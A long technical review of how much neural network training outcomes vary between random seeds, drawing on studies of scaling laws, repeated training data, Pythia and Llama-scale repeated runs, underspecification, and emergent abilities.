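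They also trained image networks of one fixed width to tell photographs of animals from photographs of vehicles, a task closer to practice. Networks with weak feature learning again had higher error and gained more from averaging. In larger systems, the spread between runs may not change smoothly with more data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a speech model to growing amounts of recorded speech and measured how unevenly its errors fell across groups of speakers. The standard deviation of this unevenness between seeds rose by a factor of 1.37 between 100 and 460 hours of speech. It exceeded the variation due to model compression in 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours, but in only 6 at 960 hours. The mix of recordings may have mattered as well as the amount, and with six seeds the study could not separate the two.

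### Growing the data and the model together

Suppose now that a developer multiplies the parameters n and the training data by the same factor. At fixed depth the seed variance should fall as n^(−1/2). Let the rest of the reducible error fall as n^(−a). The ratio between them then changes as

n^(−1/2) / n^(−a) = n^(a − 1/2).

If a is above 1/2, the seed matters more and more relative to the other errors a better model could fix, and if a is below 1/2, it matters less.

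In the polynomial task a is 2, because the data grows in step with n and the error falls as 1/P². Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the ratio by 10^1.5, or about 32. A seed variance that starts at 1% of the remaining error reaches about a third of that error after one tenfold increase and ten times the remaining error after two. Atanasov and colleagues expected realistic tasks to have smaller exponents and therefore a later crossover.

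For language models the usual estimate comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study by DeepMind of how best to divide computing power between parameters and text. Its formula is

reducible loss = A / n^α + B / D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens and A and B are constants. When n and D grow in step, the term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates, so a approaches the smaller of α and β. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla measurements and obtained 0.347 for α and 0.367 for β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also puts the two at roughly equal values near 0.35, and explains that this is why the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale.

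With a = 0.35, a tenfold increase in both parameters and data cuts the seed variance to 32% of its former value and the reducible loss to 45%. The seed's share of the reducible loss therefore falls much more slowly than the variance itself, to 0.71 times its former value (0.32/0.45). A share of 10% would fall to about 7% after one tenfold increase, 5% after two and 3.5% after three.

The result depends on how hard the data is to learn. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, two-layer language models learned artificial text of increasing complexity, and simpler text gave larger exponents. The last column below applies the n^(−1/2) law to each pair of exponents.

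| Training data | α (parameters) | β (tokens) | Effect of a tenfold increase on the seed's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with only word-pair statistics | 0.98 | 0.55 | × 1.1 |
| Text written by a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 | × 0.93 |
| Text written by a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 | × 0.92 |
| Natural text, two-layer models | 0.35 | 0.51 | × 0.71 |
| Natural text, Chinchilla's models | 0.35 | 0.37 | × 0.71 |

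This is only an illustration, since nobody measured seed variance in these experiments. The last column is crude for the two-layer models, because many of their parameters are in a vocabulary table that grows only in proportion to width. The calculation also assumes that depth stays fixed, that the split into bias and variance carries over from squared error to logarithmic loss, and that seed variance depends only on width.

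That last assumption is the one I would expect to fail first, and it does not have to fail by much.

If ten times as much training raised the seed variance at a given width by 41%, that would be enough to cancel the fall in the share, since 10^0.15 is 1.41. Vyas and colleagues found that the width needed for consistent behaviour grows with training time, and a developer who adds fresh data also trains for longer. However, Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs of larger language models slowly become more alike again late in pretraining, while runs of smaller models never do.

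The exponent is uncertain too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that the Chinchilla formula fits the Chinchilla measurements rather poorly, and that a neural network fitted to the same measurements had about half the error on held-out points. Separate fits for each model size gave values of β from 0.3 to 0.6. A β above 1/2 would not reverse the conclusion if α stays near 0.35, but the measurements are too sparse to fit α separately at each amount of data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in computing power widened.

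### Fresh text and repeated text

The calculation above treats every training token as new, but developers increasingly lack enough new text for this. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. Developers can instead train on the same text several times, which already happens unevenly within a single run. For example, GPT-3's training went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and its main web crawl less than once.

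In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how repeating training text affects model quality. They trained language models with 80 million parameters on about 1.6 billion tokens each, ranging from entirely different text to 50 million tokens repeated 32 times. An ordinary dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, could go through the same text about eight times with little harm, but its loss on held-out text rose more and more steeply after that. The total number of tokens was the same in every case, so the damage came from the repetition.

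Repeated training text probably harms a model by causing overfitting, in which the model memorises details that do not help with new text. If different runs memorise different details, repetition should also make the runs less alike. Jha and colleagues found that overfitting set in after fewer repetitions in models with more total parameters, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks on each token. A larger model could therefore be more path-dependent than a small one trained on the same repeated text. Mixing in fresh text may protect against overfitting. When Jha and colleagues combined repeated scientific papers with web text that the model saw only once, repetition did much less damage, although the same mixture did not help with computer code.

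The overall loss can vary very little from run to run, even when the training data is repeated many times. Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, repeated 16 times. They varied the two parts of the seed separately, with five runs for each.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
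| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

The loss was about 3.57, so these spreads are around 0.2% of it. If the two sources added up independently, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to rule that out, but the figures fit the explanation Kim and colleagues favour, that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation. If so, fixing the initial weights would do little to make runs repeatable unless the data order were fixed as well.

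Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found still smaller spreads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Min drew three separate pools of a billion tokens, trained the model on each for 12 to 20 passes, and compared the losses. The standard deviation was 0.0002 with batches of 32 sequences, 0.0008 with 64 and 0.0032 with 256. The losses were this close even though the runs used different text, which is a bigger change than a new seed. The difference in spread between the smallest and largest batches is more than chance would usually produce with three runs each, but the learning rate and the number of passes also changed with the batch size.

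The drop from 0.008 to 0.003 or less cannot be attributed to scale. Min's model had five times the parameters and five times the unique text, but Min also reshuffled the text on every pass and measured the loss on 100 million held-out tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues reused one order and measured the loss on 4 million.

### A steady loss with different predictions

Kim and colleagues' ensembles show that runs with nearly the same loss can still differ substantially in their predictions. Single models with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57. Averaging the outputs of more and more of these models lowered the loss towards an estimated limit of 3.34. The gap of 0.23 is 28 times the standard deviation in loss between single runs.

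The gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss equals the average KL divergence from the ensemble's probabilities to each member's, because the ensemble averages the members' log probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one. The runs therefore made noticeably different predictions, with an average KL divergence of about 0.23, even though their overall losses matched to within about 0.01.

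More overfitting widened the gap. When Kim and colleagues chose training settings that suited a large ensemble, with twice as many passes over the data and half the penalty on large weights, the single models worsened to 3.71 and the estimated limit for the ensemble improved to 3.27, nearly doubling the gap to 0.44.

Larger models did not close the gap between a single model and an ensemble when the training data stayed fixed. Kim and colleagues trained models of four sizes repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and tested ensembles of each size on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Going from one model to an ensemble of five raised average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 4.5 at 300 million, 4.4 at 600 million and 5.5 at 1.4 billion. Each score has an error of about 0.7 points, so it is not firmly established that the gain grows with model size, but there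 is no sign that it shrinks as the 1/N law would suggest. That law concerns width alone, and these models also differed in depth and training settings. The fitted curves give a loss of 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size and 3.17 for an unlimited ensemble of such models. Adding parameters while repeating the same text therefore made single runs better without making them more alike.

### Training for longer

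Repeating the data also adds training steps, but the extra steps did not make runs more alike in the speech model tested in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. Training for three passes through the 460 hours of speech instead of one left the ordinary error rate unchanged and raised the standard deviation between seeds by a factor of 1.20 on the main measure and 1.68 on another, over four matched seeds.

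*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* reports a starker example, though it varies the scale of the initial weights, which a developer chooses, rather than the seed. It trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different sizes, averaging over ten seeds at each size. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, every version fitted its training images almost perfectly, but test accuracy ranged from about 85% for the smallest initial weights to about 59% for the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left the spread essentially unchanged. A well-tuned recipe, with a learning rate a hundred times higher, momentum, a penalty on large weights and randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread to 0.0 points in 200 passes, with 94.2% accuracy. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and optimisers such as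 Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, also generally weakened the dependence on the initial weights.

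## Do repeated pretraining runs of language models converge as the models grow?

Repeated pretraining runs converge in some respects as language models grow. They usually finish with similar benchmark scores at sizes from 14 million to 7 billion parameters. The probabilities behind those scores also become more alike in larger models, but the one direct test of this stops at 410 million parameters. Failed runs are evidence against convergence, because in the two studies that repeated runs at several sizes, every run that failed on ordinary data was at the largest size.

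### Fifty runs at five sizes

The widest test of model size is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which retrained five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Including the original runs, there were ten seeds per size and fifty runs in all. Each seed set both the initial weights and the data order. Because the software shuffles whole documents before joining them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens, a new seed also changed how the sequences were assembled. Models of every size trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens, or some 300 billion tokens per run.

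Accuracy rose with model size, and runs of the same size mostly scored alike. To find exceptions, van der Wal and colleagues used four question sets that models of every size answered better than chance. For each set and size, they flagged any run whose final score was more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten runs.

| Parameters | Outliers among 10 runs | Step at which training first changed phase (average ± spread between seeds) |
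|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0 | 5,000 ± 700 |
| 31 million | 0 | 7,000 ± 700 |
| 70 million | 0 | 6,000 ± 600 |
| 160 million | 0 | 2,000 ± 0 |
| 410 million | 2 | 18,000 ± 22,600 (outliers left out) |

The last column comes from a second analysis, in which the team computed summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) and fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers missed a transition that the stable runs made, then fell back to an earlier state, and their loss also spiked. Signs of trouble appeared in the weights long before they appeared in the scores, but reliably forecasting the final score still required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Even without the outliers, the 410-million-parameter runs changed state at far more variable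 times than runs of the smaller models.

The outlier runs scored poorly on all four tasks. The team rescaled each task's ten scores to a standard deviation of one, then averaged the four tasks for each run. The variance of that average would be 0.25 if scores on the tasks were unrelated and 1 if each run had the same relative score on all four. It was 0.98 at 410 million parameters and between 0.58 and 0.84 at the smaller sizes.

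Two failures are too few to establish that larger models fail more often. If failure were unrelated to size, both would still be among the ten largest models about 4% of the time, and both would be at the same size, whichever it was, about 18% of the time. Ten runs without a failure also do not prove that a size is safe. The outlier rule compares each run only with others of the same size, so it would find no outliers among ten widely scattered runs, and it cannot show whether the ordinary spread narrows as models grow.

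Runs with similar scores still often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured per-item agreement with Cohen's κ. Like error consistency, κ corrects for chance, but it compares the options the runs chose, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models were still giving the same wrong default answers. By step 10,000 it had dropped to about 0.5, where it stayed until the end of training. With four options, each chosen about equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The team puts agreement at roughly this level across the whole model family, which gives little sign that answers converge with size.

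### Four phases of convergence and divergence

The results for the probabilities are more encouraging. Fehlauer and colleagues estimated the average KL divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens of held-out text, using five of the ten seeds at each of these sizes. They did this at checkpoints throughout training and found four phases.

| Training steps | What the models are learning | What happens to the runs |
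|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little, since all tokens remain about equally likely | Their distance hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | They quickly become more alike |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | They quickly become less alike |
| From 2,000 on | Finer use of the preceding text | They slowly become more alike again, if the model is large enough |

The runs move apart in the third phase even though each run's loss keeps falling. A natural explanation is that a network can start using context in many ways, whereas there is only one correct table of word frequencies.

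The turn at step 2,000 has at least two possible causes. It coincides with the appearance of induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these may steady training. They also warn that the learning rate warm-up could distort what they saw in the early phases, and the learning rate, which climbs from near zero at the start of training, peaks at about this time.

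Model size matters most in the last phase, when runs of larger models converge again faster. Runs of the smallest models barely converge and end training about as far apart as they began. By then, though, the distance reflects differences between real predictions, rather than only noise as at the start.

The result for the 410-million-parameter models probably understates convergence a little. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 at that size is one of the two outliers in *PolyPythias*, so four of the ten pairs of runs include an outlier. Even so, the larger models converged faster.

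The average also hides large differences between words. Runs come to agree closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" or "of". They stay further apart on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they end up less alike than untrained networks. Because function words tend to be frequent, the team also ran a regression on both properties together, which supported the same conclusions. Runs agreed strongly on tokens that a trained model predicts with near certainty, but agreement on other tokens varied little with predictability. Frequent tokens make up most of ordinary text, so an average over text can show convergence while the runs still differ on names and technical terms.

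Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when models had to pick the grammatical sentence from each of many pairs. They also tested MultiBERTs, a set of 25 pretraining runs of BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the runs differ only in seed, and five of them include intermediate checkpoints. There is no checkpoint between the start and step 20,000, so the first two phases cannot be seen, but a sharp divergence and a slow reconvergence appear. This suggests the pattern is not unique to Pythia. Because the runs are all the same size, they can't be used to test whether larger models converge faster.

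### Ten runs at seven billion parameters

The largest of these sets of repeated runs is from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The team trained ten models with the architecture of Llama-2-7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, on 210 billion tokens each. All ten saw the data in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. The team saved a checkpoint of each model every 10 billion tokens and tested all 210 checkpoints on 13 benchmarks.

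Such an experiment takes a lot of compute. One run used 256 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, which is about 60 hours, or 15,300 GPU-hours. The ten runs together took about 153,000 GPU-hours, while testing took only 28 per checkpoint.

The table gives the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over the 21 checkpoints, for some of the tests. The last column is the standard error from the limited number of questions, since another set of the same kind would give a slightly different score. Madaan and colleagues report this as a 95% interval, which is divided by 1.96 here so that the two columns can be compared. All figures except the number of questions are in percentage points.

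| Test | Questions | Average final score | Spread between seeds | Error from the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-C (hard school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
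| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 3,610 | 16.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU (exam questions, answered by letter) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU (same questions, answered in words) | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Most of these spreads are small. On COPA, 2.15 points is about two questions out of a hundred. Madaan and colleagues correctly conclude that seed variance is generally well below the 95% interval from test sampling, but that interval extends about two standard errors on each side. The standard deviation across seeds is larger than one standard error from test sampling on five of the fourteen tests, including the last two factual and reasoning tests above and the letter version of MMLU.

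This is more surprising than it sounds. Suppose that run after run gets question i right with probability pᵢ, and that luck on one question has nothing to do with luck on another. The variance of the score between runs is then

(sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)) / N² ≤ p × (1 − p) / N,

where N is the number of questions and p is the average of the pᵢ. The right-hand side is the square of the standard error. Independent luck on each question can therefore never make the seed spread larger than the standard error. Where it is larger, something must be shifting many answers in the same run together.

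A benchmark's variance across seeds depends on the question format as well as on the model. On MMLU, for example, the models scored at chance, about 25%, when they had to answer by letter, even after 210 billion tokens. A model that is guessing may favour one letter, and which letter could easily depend on the seed. When the same models had to judge the answers written out in words, they did better and the spread across seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points.

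The measured difference between runs also depends on how a benchmark is scored. Benchmarks normally mark each answer right or wrong, so a tiny change in probability can change the mark. Madaan and colleagues also recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen answer. On ARC-C, the spread between the final models was 2.2% of the average score but about 0.3% of the average probability.

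Two further findings show no steady decline in seed variance as models train on more text. In the three benchmarks that the team plotted in detail, the spread between runs stayed about constant while performance improved. At the very end of training, the spread was below the average in the table on HellaSwag (0.12 versus 0.21) and above it on HumanEval (1.75 versus 1.11). With ten runs, a standard deviation of 1.11 has a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.0, so the HumanEval difference may well be noise.

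### Why a smaller model looked much noisier

*Physics of Language Models* seems to contradict the 7-billion result. Its eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model varied so much that most of the differences between network designs could not be distinguished from the variation between runs. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), up to 3 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), 1 to 3 on most other multiple-choice tests, and up to 9 on tests where the model had to write out an answer.

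Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups report variation. The fluctuations of 1 to 3 points at 1.3 billion parameters are described as swings, which most naturally means the gap between the best and worst run, while Madaan and colleagues give standard deviations. For normally distributed results, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs averages about 3.1 standard deviations. The 7-billion-parameter models would then show gaps of about 2.5 points on ARC-C, 1.7 on SIQA (questions about social situations), 1.3 on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and 0.6 on HellaSwag. All but the HellaSwag gap fall within the range for the smaller models, and HellaSwag scores were relatively stable at both sizes.

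The choice of what to vary between runs explains little, because the 1.3-billion-parameter models differed substantially even when the data order was fixed, as it was in the 7-billion-parameter runs.

The largest gaps between runs were 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, two tests of finding facts in documents. Dividing by 2.85, the average gap in standard deviations between the highest and lowest of eight runs, gives standard deviations of about 3 points, higher than any in the table above. *Physics of Language Models* attributes this to small models not yet having the skills that many benchmarks test. Its 1.3-billion-parameter models scored 30 to 36% on the simplest questions that required combining two facts, where guessing gives about a third. Skills can also appear suddenly. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model whose score on the letter version of MMLU jumped at around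 800 billion tokens. If runs acquire a skill at slightly different times, scores measured around then will vary widely, and more training or a larger model would let all the runs acquire it before they are tested. On this account, noise on a given benchmark falls with scale once models have the skill it tests, and reappears on harder benchmarks.

Test size also affects the spread, as COPA and HumanEval show, but it doesn't fully explain it. BIG-Bench Hard has over 6,000 questions and a wider spread than PIQA, which has under 2,000.

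The two sets of runs are poorly suited to detecting an effect of model size. Under the 1/N law for width N, going from 1.3 to 7 billion parameters at fixed depth should cut the standard deviation by about a third, which is too small a change to detect reliably by comparing eight runs with ten. The two groups also differed in their training text, the amount of it, and their batch sizes (about 200,000 tokens per step versus 4.1 million). The comparison is equally consistent with the theoretical decline and with no decline.

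### Three seeds at three billion, and a deliberate nudge

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) filled in a size between these two, though with few seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, they trained models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly on 21 billion tokens. They repeated only two of their recipes with three seeds, both at 3 billion parameters and on one mixture of text. Every other configuration is a single run. The ranges given with the main results measure how much a score varied between checkpoints, not between seeds. Three seeds at one size cannot show a trend with size and give only a rough idea of the spread, even though one of these 3-billion-parameter runs took about 1,136 GPU-hours.

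The study is more informative about a different kind of path dependence, the effect of a developer's choice. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained some models for 500 steps on artificial sequences of interleaved brackets, then pretrained them on ordinary text from those weights. This warm-up raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Control models given 500 warm-up steps on ordinary text changed by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points, so the extra steps alone do not explain the gain.

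At 3 billion parameters, the advantage was still 1.2 to 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens, depending on the text. At 7 billion parameters, it averaged 0.6 points, about half the advantage from the same text at 3 billion, and it remained positive at every checkpoint Yamaguchi and colleagues compared. They note that the 7-billion-parameter model had seen only about a third as many tokens per parameter, so the smaller advantage may reflect shorter training.

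On one mixture of text, the model with the warm-up was about as good after 63 billion tokens as the ordinary one was after 84 billion. This head start could eventually disappear, so it doesn't prove that warm-up leads to a different final model. But it lasted through these runs. A systematic difference at the start can evidently have a longer-lasting effect than a change of seed, even in models whose scores barely vary between seeds.

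### A contrast from chemistry

Language models of molecules allow a cleaner test of the effect of model size. Mostafanejad, Saxe and Crawford (2026, *BERTology of Molecular Property Prediction*) trained three sizes of BERT to fill in missing parts of molecules written as text. They trained every size on ten passes through the same 95 million molecules, using five combinations of seeds for the initial weights and the data sampling.

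| Model | Average validation loss | 95% interval | Interval as share of loss | Standard deviation | Runs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.4696 | ± 0.0053 | 1.1% | 0.0043 | 5 |
| Small | 0.1836 | ± 0.0008 | 0.4% | 0.0007 | 5 |
| Base | 0.1359 | ± 0.0011 | 0.8% | 0.0007 | 4 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the interval shrank to about a fifth of its width. The loss also fell, to less than a third of its value, so relative to the loss the interval narrowed only from 1.1% to 0.8%.

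The decline is also uneven, with nearly all of it between Tiny and Small. The interval widens slightly from Small to Base, even though the standard deviation is the same, because Base has four runs and Small has five.

The fifth Base run diverged, with its loss rising instead of falling, and ended at a validation loss of 4.72 with 13% accuracy. It diverged again when Mostafanejad and colleagues repeated it, so they left it out of the averages. Excluding it is sensible if the aim is to describe a working model, but including it would raise the Base standard deviation from 0.0007 to about 2. When they changed how they split molecules into tokens, one of three Base runs diverged, with a different pair of seeds. None of the Tiny or Small runs in these comparisons diverged.

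These failures may come from training large models with settings that suit small ones. Mostafanejad and colleagues used the same learning rate at all three sizes, and a rate that is safe for a narrow network can be too high for a wide one. Yamaguchi and colleagues lowered their learning rate at 7 billion parameters to keep training stable. If this is the cause, careful tuning should prevent most such failures, but a developer who tunes on small models and then trains a large one once would have little warning.

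### Which comparisons change only the size?

These studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of size.

| Comparison | Seeds | What changes besides size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Wal and colleagues, 14 to 410 million parameters | 10 per size | Nothing in the data or number of steps | Scores mostly stable at every size, with both outliers at the largest |
| Fehlauer and colleagues, same models | 5 per size | Nothing in the data or number of steps | Larger models' probabilities converge faster |
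| Mostafanejad and colleagues, three sizes of BERT | 5 per size | Nothing in the data or number of passes | Spread of loss falls, then levels off, with failures at the largest |
| *Physics of Language Models* at 1.3 billion against Madaan and colleagues at 7 billion | 8 and 10 | Text, amount of text, batch size, most benchmarks | Similar spread on the tests they share |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, 3 billion | 3 | No second size with repeated seeds | No evidence on size |

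When models of different sizes train on the same text, the larger ones get less text per parameter. In *PolyPythias*, the 14-million-parameter model trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter and the 410-million-parameter model on about 730. Developers who follow the Chinchilla study use about 20. Accuracy dropped at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000 for every model size except the largest, so part of the difference between large and small models may come from the small ones training far past the point where more training helped.

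If each model stopped training at 20 tokens per parameter, the 70-million-parameter model would stop after about 670 steps and the 160-million model after about 1,500, both while their runs were still moving apart. The 410-million model would stop after about 4,000, just after its runs began to come together. A 7-billion model would train for about 67,000 steps of the same size, far into reconvergence if the four phases come at the same steps in larger models. Larger models would then converge both because they reconverge faster and because they train for longer. Comparing the probabilities from the ten 7-billion runs could test this directly, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, the checkpoints were not public as of 2025.

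## Which behaviours still differ between runs whose overall scores agree?

Runs with nearly equal overall scores still differ in behaviour that the training data does not determine, and in abilities that models of their size acquire only some of the time. These differences do not shrink steadily with scale. If small models never acquire an ability and large ones always do, then at sizes in between, whether a run acquires it depends on chance, so runs can become less alike before they become more alike. Some simple internal mechanisms, however, appear at almost the same point in training in every run.

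### Many models fit the same data

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the first large demonstration in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, with examples from image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They distinguished underspecification from the more familiar problem of models relying on misleading clues in the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around a suspicious patch of skin, and a model trained on such photographs can learn to look for the ink. Because the ink helps in training, every run should learn to use it and fail in the same way without it. When the data leaves open which clues to use, identically trained runs fail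 in different ways.

To detect this, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a single, much larger network, BiT, which had already been trained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, artificially damaged ones, and ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual settings. Each cell gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

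| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs differed in accuracy over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a run's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. The larger network, BiT, was far more accurate on every test, but its runs were closer together than ResNet-50's on only two of the five tests with unusual images. This is a rough comparison of network sizes, because BiT also had much more training data and its runs all shared one pretrained starting point, which should have made them more alike.

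Since then, researchers have trained many more runs of small models on tasks where they know in advance which solutions are possible. The runs often fall into separate groups instead of scattering around one average.

### How disagreement can rise before it falls

Suppose an ability is all-or-nothing, and a run acquires it with probability p. Score a run 1 if it has the ability and 0 if not. The average score across runs is p, and the variance is

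p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 1/2.

| p | Standard deviation between runs | Chance that two runs differ | Chance that three runs all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 9.5% | 86% |

If p rises with scale, each ability goes from appearing in no runs to appearing in all of them, and the variance between runs is high in the middle. Comparing only the two smaller models in the table would therefore suggest that scale makes training less repeatable, while comparing only the two larger ones would suggest that it makes training more repeatable.

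An overall score can hide all of this. Suppose a benchmark weighs 200 abilities equally, with ten at p = 1/2 and the other 190 the same in every run. The standard deviation of the score is √(10 × 0.25)/200, or 0.8 percentage points, yet two runs will differ in five whole abilities on average. If harder abilities enter the uncertain range as fast as easier ones leave it, the number of uncertain abilities stays at ten and the spread of the overall score does not shrink. That would fit the ten 7-billion-parameter runs described earlier, whose spread on three benchmarks stayed about constant while their scores improved, although other explanations fit too.

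The argument depends on p rising with scale, which would not happen in the exact ties described earlier. The solution that eventually dominates also may not be the one the developer wanted.

### Hundreds of seeds at several sizes

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested how the distribution of outcomes across training runs changes with model size. They studied emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly when a model reaches a certain scale. Researchers usually train one model per size, so a sudden jump could just mean that one run was lucky and the one before it was not.

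They began with small transformers trained from scratch on two tasks. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit ones. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of up to 60. The last two rows of the table, on exam questions and grammar, come from separate experiments.

| Task | What grew | Runs per setting | Smallest models | Largest models |
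|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Width from 64 to 768 units, or depth from 1 to 12 layers | 200 | All fail | Most succeed, some still fail |
| Counting | Width from 64 to 1,024 units, or depth from 1 to 8 layers | 250 | All fail at one layer | The failing group disappears |
| MMLU exam questions | Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | 80 | Two groups | All at chance level or better |
| Question formation | Depth from 3 to 6 layers | 80 | One group, about 70% correct | Most at 100%, some at 0% |

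The addition runs followed the predicted path. At the smallest sizes, no run could handle the longer numbers. At three layers, or at a width of two attention heads (128 units), the runs abruptly split into some that could and others that could not. After that, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. The most common outcome still jumped from failure to success at one point, and a researcher with one run per size would probably have seen that jump. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, so it did not come from marking answers strictly right or wrong.

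In counting, failed runs disappeared at the largest sizes, but p, the share of runs that succeed, did not rise smoothly. As four-layer counting models got wider, average accuracy first fell and then recovered. Accuracy among the successful runs kept rising with width, but for a while fewer runs succeeded.

Pretraining a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the team simulated it. They took a pretrained Qwen2.5 model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs were in the upper group. Raising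 the share of exam questions therefore moved p from near 0 to near 1, and the runs disagreed most in between.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no failing group at a 10% share of exam questions. Its runs did split in the same way at smaller shares, so the larger model also had a range where the outcome was uncertain, but it needed less data to get beyond it. The comparison of sizes isn't clean, because the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two. The runs also shared most of their starting weights and were relearning a skill that the original model already had. Even so, the distribution of their overall training losses had one smooth peak, while their ability to answer the questions fell into two groups.

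### Two rules of grammar

In the table, question formation is the task on which the larger models disagree more. To turn "The dog that can't swim will bark" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb: "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and produces "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules give the right answer for "The dog will chase the cat that can't swim". If all the training questions are like that, a model can learn either rule.

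Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers on such questions with 50 seeds per dataset. Every run scored 100% on new questions of the familiar, ambiguous kind. Questions that separate the rules gave very different results, and the deciding factor was a side task in which the model merely repeated statements:

- If the statements never had a clause in the middle, as "that can't swim" is in the first example, none of the 50 runs learned the correct rule.
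- If all the statements had such a clause, the runs strongly favoured the correct rule.
- If the statements were mixed, some runs kept changing their behaviour during training. The runs that settled ended near 0% or near 100%.

In the first case, the model learned the same rule whatever the seed, and the outcome was bad. Low variance across seeds shows only that the data and training method determine which rule the model learns, and that rule can still be wrong.

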